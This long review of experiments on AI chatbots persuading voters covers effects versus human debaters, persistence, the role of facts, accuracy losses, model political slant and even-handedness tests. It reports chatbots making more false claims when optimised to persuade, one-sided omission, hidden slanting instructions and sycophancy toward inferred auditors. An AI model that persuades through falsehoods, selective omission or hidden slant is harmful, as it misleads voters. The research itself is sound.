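These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the elections. The 9.4 points measure one chatbot's effect against a control group, while the 10 points in Canada and Poland measure the difference between the effects of two opposing chatbots. On a comparable measure, a policy conversation moved British participants nearly twice as far as a conversation about candidates moved Canadians or Poles.

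Conversation was also more persuasive than a single message. Participants who talked to the model moved more than those who only read a 200-word argument it had written, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5 (52% more). The written argument alone therefore moved people by about 7 points, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation.

The conversations in these experiments averaged seven rounds, which can also hold far more material than 200 words. The advantage may therefore come partly from the amount of argument rather than the exchange itself. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US studies in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

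### Chatbots against skilled people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants in the UK had a text conversation about one of ten policy positions without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI shifted their views by about 13 points relative to a non-political control conversation, a larger effect than any group of human persuaders had.

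| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected lay people | The 87 who did best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 56 people, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
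| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after training with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching may have made them slightly more persuasive, but the 1-point improvement was within the margin of error.

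The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The next section covers whether the extra words work by informing people.

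The format also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces. The result shows that AI is better at persuading strangers by text, but not that it would be more persuasive than a friend or a canvasser at the door.

A final experiment in the series measured behaviour by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The sums are small, but people were giving away their own money, which is harder than moving a slider.

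### Differences between models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared models from four companies in two US experiments with 19,145 people in total. The issues were whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition and whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The researchers measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their results are in percentage points rather than points on a scale.

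In the first experiment, the chatbots argued for the tuition policy and against the higher minimum wage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues, at 22.4 percentage points on tuition and 15.9 on the minimum wage. The smallest effects were 18.8 on tuition, from xAI's Grok 4, and 11.7 on the minimum wage, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on both. The second experiment used newer models, and across the two experiments Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least.

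The most and least persuasive models differed by about 4 percentage points, much less than the effect of talking to any of them. A campaign would therefore lose little by using its second choice of model. It could also have used any of the four models in the first experiment, since each one argued its assigned side in every conversation.

Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness among the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models they used in Canada, or between GPT and DeepSeek in Poland.

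Bigger models tend to be more persuasive, but training can matter more than size. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size, but which OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages, differed by 3.5 points.

Small models can also be made as persuasive as some larger ones. The researchers built a model that predicted which of several possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and used it to choose the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. So even if large companies stopped their chatbots from campaigning, a determined group could build a fairly good substitute.

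### How much lasts

Lin and colleagues contacted their US participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. In their main estimate, about a third of the original effect remained. They compared how far each person had moved right after the conversation with how far that person still was from their starting point at the follow-up. On average, each point of immediate movement went with 0.34 points of lasting movement.

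This method has a weakness because people's answers are noisy. Suppose someone's real position is 40, but they carelessly answer 35 before the conversation and then 40 both times afterwards. The chatbot would appear to have moved them 5 points permanently, even if it had no effect. Lin and colleagues adjust for the starting answer, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, and the simulations they use to support the method assume the first two answers contain no such noise.

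A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups avoids this. In that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, or about 0.7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. For stated votes, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, but the pro-Trump chatbot had no remaining effect on the share choosing Trump. The follow-up had a smaller sample and a smaller effect to detect, so it couldn't show whether the effect lasted.

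The evidence for policies is stronger. In the 2025 UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months.

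If the effects of chatbot conversations about candidates fade at a similar rate, those from the spring would be mostly gone by November. A campaign would do better to wait until the last few weeks, when the other side would be competing hardest for the same voters' attention.

### Compared with advertising and canvassing

Traditional campaigning changes few votes, so a chatbot could outperform it with a modest effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 randomised experiments on political advertising and concluded in 2020 that its effects are small regardless of the context, message, sender or audience. As the first section noted, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. Kalla and Broockman reviewed field experiments on campaign contact, such as door-knocking, phone calls and mail, and estimated in 2018 that its average effect on people's choice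 of candidate in US general elections was about zero.

Even the small shifts in the US presidential experiment look large compared with these figures, but differences in method favor the chatbots. The chatbot studies paid people for their attention, while canvassers interrupt people at home and most viewers of a television advertisement would rather be watching something else. The chatbot experiments also measured opinions immediately, while field experiments often measure them days or weeks later, after some of the effect has faded.

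One referee noted that people who choose to chat with an AI may be more open to new arguments than people who don't. Lin and colleagues agreed that people who join survey panels and take part in AI studies may show larger effects than others. They added that the effects they found in the US were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods more fairly by testing both in the same experiment. On the tuition policy, they randomly assigned some people to watch a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for it. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the chatbots. The chatbots' effect was about 50% larger, but the video took much less of people's time.

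The video, an ordinary advertisement, raised support by 13.5 points when researchers paid people to watch it and asked them about a policy immediately afterwards. The setting and the topic, rather than the technology, may therefore explain much of why chatbots had larger effects than real campaigns.

The researchers had planned the same test for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used a figure from an earlier study, in which a video had moved opinion by 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two studies' participants lowered that figure to 5.9 points. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points on average, which is 3.9 points more than the unadjusted video figure and 7.7 more than the adjusted one.

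### From points to votes

The number of votes changed by a shift on the 0–100 scale depends on how many people are near the middle. If everyone votes for the candidate they are closer to, and voters are spread evenly along the scale, a 3-point move switches 3% of them. In a polarised country, perhaps only 4% of voters are between 40 and 60. If they are spread evenly within that range, the same move switches 0.6% of all voters.

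Asking people directly how they would vote avoids having to guess how many are near the middle. In the US experiment, the share of people choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points from before the pro-Harris conversation to after it. The number of votes this might gain in a real election is roughly:

votes gained = voters × share who have the conversation × change in stated vote × share of the change that lasts

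In a state with 5 million voters, if 5% have the conversation and 26% of its 2.1-percentage-point effect lasts until election day, the campaign gains about 1,400 votes (5,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.021 × 0.26). That is less than 0.03% of the total, which would matter only in an extremely close race. If every voter had the conversation the day before the election and none of the effect faded, the gain would be 105,000 votes.

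The difference between 1,400 and 105,000 comes entirely from assumptions about reach and timing, which these experiments weren't designed to test. The calculation also assumes that people vote as they told researchers they would, and that unpaid voters respond like paid participants. It leaves out the opposing campaign, which could run its own chatbot and cancel out much of the gain. But if all the new votes came from the opponent's supporters, each one would change the margin by two votes.

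Getting voters to talk to the chatbot may be the hardest part for a campaign, since those who moved the most opposed the chatbot's candidate and so have the least reason to start a conversation with it. Lin and colleagues call this a major challenge. A campaign could hide the persuasion inside an assistant that people already use, but this approach mostly failed in an eight-week field experiment.

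## Does a chatbot persuade by informing?

AI stopped being more persuasive than coached debaters once researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed. A longer reply has room for more facts, but also for more stories, flattery and repetition. Experiments that varied the chatbots' instructions suggest that factual claims matter most, at least for changing attitudes. This may not count as informing people, because some of the claims were false and a persuader chooses which true ones to mention.

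### Eight ways to argue

In 2025 experiments in the UK, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned chatbots to one of eight strategies. These included storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about the listener's experiences and listening without judgement). An information prompt told the model to focus on facts and evidence. For comparison, a basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

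The information prompt worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on the 0–100 scale, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next-best strategy beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, but chatbots may just be bad at them, since deep canvassing, for example, was designed for a conversation between two people, often on a doorstep.

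The researchers also measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts were close to those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). Strategies that produced more claims changed people's opinions more (a correlation of 0.77), and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. At that rate, the difference would correspond to at least 4.5 points.

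The evidence that the information prompt increased persuasion is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims explains the increase. Participants got their chatbot's instructions at random, so the prompt must have caused the extra persuasion. The link between information density and persuasion is only a correlation across a few strategies, and its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Asking for facts might also make replies longer, more confident or better organised. A cleaner test would keep replies the same length and vary only the number of claims.

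The results of training models to persuade also suggest that something besides the number of claims matters. The reward model from the previous section, which chooses among replies, made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims explain only about 0.35 points of that gain. The reward model may also have picked more relevant or better-written claims. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all versions of the experiment, and 75% among models that companies had trained themselves.

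Bigger models were reliably more persuasive only among those that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among the companies' own models, persuasiveness did not reliably increase with size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both of those are probably much larger.

### Taking the facts away

Lin and colleagues compiled a list of 27 persuasion strategies, ranging from politeness to stirring up anger, partly from earlier research and partly from an AI model's suggestions. Two language models then rated how much each conversation transcript used each strategy. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of persuasion, according to Vargiu and Nai, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive.

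This evidence is also correlational. A chatbot might offer more facts to people who ask serious questions, and those people might be easier to persuade anyway. In the referees' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Vargiu and Nai also pointed out that the prompt had told the chatbots to be respectful and fact-based, so it was no surprise that they mostly were.

The researchers responded with experiments in Canada and Poland in which they told some of the chatbots not to use facts. The table shows how far, on average, people's preferences moved during the conversation towards the candidate the chatbot supported.

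| Candidate | Standard chatbot (points) | Chatbot told to avoid facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Without facts, the chatbots lost at least half their effect. The one supporting Nawrocki even moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

However, the prompt banned rationality, counterevidence and "reason-based persuasion strategies" as well as facts. One referee called it "extremely lobotomizing" and found it hard to imagine what a model could usefully write under those rules. Chatbots given this prompt also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and did less to answer objections in advance. The experiment therefore shows that facts and reasoning together cause much of the effect, but it can't separate their contributions.

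These results are a problem for theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people dismiss facts that threaten their side. Lin and colleagues argue that if this were true, facts should have done little to persuade a candidate's opponents, yet opponents moved the most. Supporters had less room to move, which could partly explain that difference, but the theories would still have trouble explaining why opponents moved at all and why the chatbots were less persuasive without facts.

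Facts may also be less persuasive when people distrust whoever supplies them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that facts seem to work so well for chatbots because people may see humans as more fallible than machines. This can't be the whole explanation, because AI also beat the debaters when participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

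### Tailoring and conversation

Many worries about political chatbots concern personalisation, where a campaign uses what it knows about someone to choose the argument most likely to persuade them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* says most scholars agree that such targeting is persuasive. In the UK experiments, though, personalisation added very little to the chatbots' persuasiveness.

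Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The other two added nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party, and used all this information to train the model or to choose its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point.

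In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to use broadly appealing arguments instead of personalised ones. This reduced the 9.9-point gap between the opposing chatbots by 1.6 points, which was well within the margin of error. The interval runs from a 6.0-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase, so personalisation could still have mattered a lot. The UK estimate is much more precise.

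A chatbot that knows nothing about someone in advance can still respond to what they write, which is another kind of tailoring. Argyle and colleagues tested both kinds in two US experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
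- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds

Most of these moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would have missed a benefit from tailoring as small as the one in the UK.

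The results of the two sets of experiments seem to differ more on conversation, which added about 3 points to the effect of a written message in the UK. The content may explain the difference. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument each participant received, and these arguments were largely the same in all four versions. If conversation persuades mainly by delivering more material, it should have little advantage over a single message that makes much the same case.

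The motivational interviews fit this explanation. They gave people no new information or arguments and were often the least persuasive, with no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in the UK experiments from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did. The scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset of claims (a correlation of 0.84).

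The most persuasive prompt made the chatbots less accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Several changes to the models or their training also affected persuasion and accuracy:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
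|---|---|---|
| Using a reward model to choose Llama's replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training Llama to imitate earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not detectable) | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |

David Rand, a senior author of both this research and the election experiments, told Science News that a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts will "run out of good ones" and start using worse ones.

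The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average in the experiments was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The number of accurate claims a person hears would therefore rise from about 5 to 16, while the number of inaccurate ones would rise proportionally more, from about 1 to 7.

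The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may not be inevitable. Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations made it more accurate without making it detectably less persuasive. Among the models the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. All of the models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have more good facts to use before running out.

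### Do falsehoods persuade?

Inaccurate claims could be a side effect of making more claims, or they could be persuasive in themselves, since a made-up statistic can be as impressive as needed. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

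The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also compared all versions of their experiments and found no sign that inaccurate claims made the model more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims.

Lin and colleagues found no link between accuracy and persuasion either. In their US experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot was much less accurate than the pro-Harris one but no more persuasive. Conversations about policy, however, were more accurate and more persuasive than conversations about the candidates' personal qualities. The researchers didn't control how accurate the chatbots were, so they can't rule out other explanations.

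The evidence therefore suggests that false claims persuade no better than true ones, though they may persuade about as well. If they do, a campaign that cares only about winning has little reason to check its chatbot's claims unless it expects someone to catch the mistakes.

### Which side was less accurate

Lin and colleagues used a web-connected model from the AI company Perplexity to rate the accuracy of their chatbots' statements, again on a scale from 0 to 100. In the US experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's.

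A biased fact-checker could produce a gap like this, so the researchers tested Perplexity's judgement. On 207 online articles, a Perplexity model agreed with the average of three professional fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The researchers also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans about its ratings of 80 statements from the experiment. On average, the group agreed with every rating, though often only mildly.

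The gap also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants. Every model's pro-Trump replies were less accurate.

Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates in Canada and Poland were also less accurate, but the gaps were much smaller, about 2 points in Canada and 6 in Poland. In Massachusetts, the chatbots for and against legalising psychedelics were about equally accurate. Three elections aren't many, and only one had a large gap, so the inaccuracy may have more to do with particular candidates than with the right in general.

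Vargiu and Nai suggest that the chatbots may reflect imbalances in models' knowledge. The available material supporting some candidates may also contain more errors, which a chatbot would repeat. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### True claims that mislead

Perplexity's scores reflect more than whether statements are true. It gave 75 out of 100 to a passage about Trump's promises to protect Social Security and Medicare because the passage left out his earlier openness to cuts. But it gave 95 to another pro-Trump passage, about a tax on unrealised capital gains, while noting that the passage was biased. It therefore treated one-sidedness inconsistently, and treating it differently could have widened or narrowed the gap between the candidates.

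As the fire station example showed, a list of true claims can mislead by what it leaves out. Such omissions can also escape both fact-checks and knowledge tests. Suppose a chatbot is campaigning for a mayor's re-election and tells a voter three things:

- Burglaries have fallen by 20% since the mayor took office.
- The city has hired 40 police officers in that time.
- The mayor's opponent voted against the latest police budget.

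All three are true. But burglaries fell by 35% in neighbouring cities, 60 officers left the force in the same period, and the opponent voted against the budget because it was too small. The voter will probably think the city has more police than before, though it has 20 fewer.

A fact-checker who looked at each of the chatbot's three claims separately would rate them all accurate. The voter would also do better on a quiz about those claims, so a test of political knowledge could make the conversation look like a success. The test would reveal the problem only if it included questions about what the chatbot left out, such as whether the police force had grown.

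Rand likewise says, in a piece republished by The Good Men Project, that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes an ideal in which people change their minds because of the better argument. She notes that this requires them to be able to consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot instructed to persuade supplies information for only one. The opponent's chatbot could supply the rest, but only to voters who talk to both.

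### From opinions to signatures

Facts seem to be less useful for getting people to act. In the 2026 petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had models try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign a petition, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

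The conversations also affected donations. In the first study, people gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with that organisation when they could switch it to another charity. In the second study, the share choosing the organisation over an alternative rose by 6.1 percentage points.

The information prompt was good at changing opinions but not at getting signatures. In the first study, it raised support for the petitions by 0.20 SD, against 0.07 for other prompts, but had about the same effect on signing (12 percentage points against 13). The second study compared eight strategies. Information was again among the best for changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing:

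| Strategy | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All the strategies combined | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan how they would act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

This matches the pattern for self-reported learning, which was associated with changes in attitudes but not with signing. Those ratings measure only how much people felt they had learned, and people might have counted false claims they believed.

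Information still increased signing by 16 points, which is a large effect. Every strategy in the second study had an effect between 16 and 24 points, and such a narrow range makes it hard to detect a relation between signing and anything else. The lack of a correlation therefore doesn't prove that learning is irrelevant.

The difference between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters may explain these results. Facts can give someone who opposes nuclear disarmament a reason to change their mind. Supporters who haven't signed anything already have a reason to, so a plan or a nudge may help them more than another fact. This would explain why, as the first section noted, attitudes changed mainly among non-supporters and signing increased mainly among supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' attitudes changed less just because they had little room to move on the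 attitude scale, and concluded that this wasn't the reason.

A campaign might therefore want a chatbot that gives undecided voters many facts and a different one for its own supporters. But signing a petition takes only a minute or two, and the experiments don't show whether the same approach would get people to vote.

### Facts and rhetoric

In these experiments, listing evidence was a better way to change someone's mind than using more rhetorical techniques, some of which were most useful for getting people to act on views they already held. These results conflict with what people often assume, which is that facts educate while rhetoric persuades, and that a chatbot that calmly lists evidence is therefore safer than one that tells moving stories.

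A factual tone doesn't show that a chatbot is designed to teach. Someone who wants to know whether they have learned about an issue or just heard one side's case could ask for the strongest facts on the other side, check them, and see whether they still hold their new opinion.

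## Does a chatbot that is only asked to explain still move opinions?

Someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude about a tax proposal is normally using a default chatbot, meaning one that hasn't been told to persuade. Its reply will include some facts and leave out others, so it could influence people without anyone intending it to. In experiments, default chatbots have had little or no detectable effect on opinions, usually much less than chatbots told to persuade.

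### How slanted are the answers?

Researchers often measure a model's political slant with a questionnaire. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, told 41 models to pretend to be US voters and answer 46 policy questions from a national survey. Every model's answers fell on the Democratic side. About half of the models' positions on particular issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

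Much of this slant seems to come from the later stages of training, when companies turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot. The researchers compared raw and chatbot versions of three models and found that the raw versions were mostly near the political centre, while the chatbot versions were close to strong Democrats.

A questionnaire that demands a one-word answer probably exaggerates the slant that voters see. Aldahoul and colleagues also took about a thousand political questions that people had really asked ChatGPT, put them to five newer models, and had three other models classify the replies. Most were neutral:

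| Model | Conservative (%) | Neutral (%) | Liberal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (the original replies) | 6.5 | 80.8 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 79.6 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 76.2 | 20.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4 | 66.2 | 20.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0 | 64.4 | 29.6 |

These percentages are rough because the three judges often disagreed. A model can also look balanced on average when its individual replies are slanted, and a voter who asks one question sees only one reply. Grok's liberal and conservative replies come closer to cancelling out than those of the other newer models, but a third of its replies took a side. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice.

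A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that standard questionnaires partly measure how models adapt to the kind of person who seems to be running the test. If so, the same model may sound less left-wing to a conservative user. But models don't seem to adapt to everyone equally. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones in the debates it studied.

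Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw.

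Most of the questions involved trade-offs between values that facts alone can't settle. So although people might mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one if the facts favour one side, that probably isn't the main reason they saw slant.

### How companies test for even-handedness

Anthropic tests its models with pairs of prompts that make requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the method, and the company's code repository, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, gives the scoring rules. Suppose one pair concerned Measure 4, the fire station bond from the earlier example:

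1. The model receives the prompt "Argue that voters should pass Measure 4" and, separately, "Argue that voters should reject Measure 4".
2. It answers the first with three paragraphs about the floods at the present station, and the second with three paragraphs about the $110 annual cost and the town's last building project.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the evidence and persuasiveness of the two replies. It can choose the yes reply, the no reply, or "similarly helpful".
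4. If the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%, the pair passes. The model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

This pair would probably pass. If the model had instead answered the second prompt with a few bullet points, the pair would probably fail.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models for political even-handedness, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 US political topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026.

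Having a Claude model grade other Claude models could bias the scores, but GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on 92% of the pairs in a subsample. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar test. The companies' scores are still hard to compare because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which tells it to be balanced, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The graders also disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the prompt asked.

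A score of 95% doesn't show which side the other 5% favoured. On 1,350 pairs, 5% is about 68 failures, and a model would get the same score whether those failures all favoured Democrats or were evenly split.

The test also can't detect every kind of slanted selection. A chatbot could write an equally good case for each side on request and still mention the tax before the floods whenever someone asks a neutral question, such as "What would Measure 4 do?" A voter who asks that gets a single reply, so there is no opposing reply to compare it with.

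The test may also reward false balance. Suppose a user asks in one prompt for evidence that the present fire station floods, and in the other for evidence that it doesn't. An honest model could cite two floods in its first reply but would have little to offer in its second. The grader might fail this pair but pass one in which the model had padded the weaker case. Anthropic tells the grader to consider accuracy when it compares explanations, which may help, but the grader still has to rate whether the two replies are similarly helpful.

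OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that deals with some of these problems. It has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. For each topic, one prompt is neutral, two are mildly liberal or conservative, and two are emotionally charged, one from each side. A grader model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, including leaving out one side's perspective and presenting political opinions as the model's own. OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral prompts produced little bias, while charged prompts produced more, especially the liberal ones.

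OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Those replies include recipes and computer code, so the rate for political questions could be higher. If one reply in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all replies would equal 2% of the political ones. The test also left out web search, which ChatGPT can now use when people ask about elections, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

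### Conversations about Biden and Trump

A slanted reply doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does during the 2024 US presidential campaign, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic nominee. They had 695 registered voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. A control group of 240 people wrote down their own thoughts instead. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, but the replies tended to favour Biden, even in conversations with Trump supporters.

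Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates. Among those who talked to a chatbot, Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the control group, the increase was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. Trump supporters and undecided people moved towards Biden, while Biden's supporters still gave him about 93 points.

The study's best-known result is that Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This sounds much larger than a shift of 1.6 points because the researchers counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as that candidate's voter. An undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 for Biden was therefore counted as a Biden voter, and about a quarter of the undecided participants moved towards him.

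Even so, the effect was about as large as in Lin and colleagues' later study, where chatbots told to campaign for Harris or Trump each moved opinions by roughly 1.5 points. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the candidates and scales differed and Potter and colleagues' estimates have a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

It isn't clear that slanted replies caused the shift. GPT-4 had the largest estimated effect even though its replies favoured Biden the least, but the differences between models could be due to chance. Some people may have shifted because they learned something about Biden's policies. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group talked to a chatbot that leaned towards Trump.

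### Adding a slant on purpose

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to one of three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They added hidden instructions to make one version liberal and another conservative, and left the third neutral.

In one task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, then discussed their budget with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

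These figures show what a strong slant can do when a chatbot has hidden instructions to take a side, not what ordinary users experience with a default chatbot. But default chatbots may influence people in the same way. The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques and differed mainly in what they talked about. The conservative version brought up security more often, and the liberal version brought up fairness more often. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) also concludes that subtle framing by a seemingly neutral chatbot can influence political judgements.

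About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted version of the chatbot noticed its bias, and they seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't. But the groups were small, and those who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

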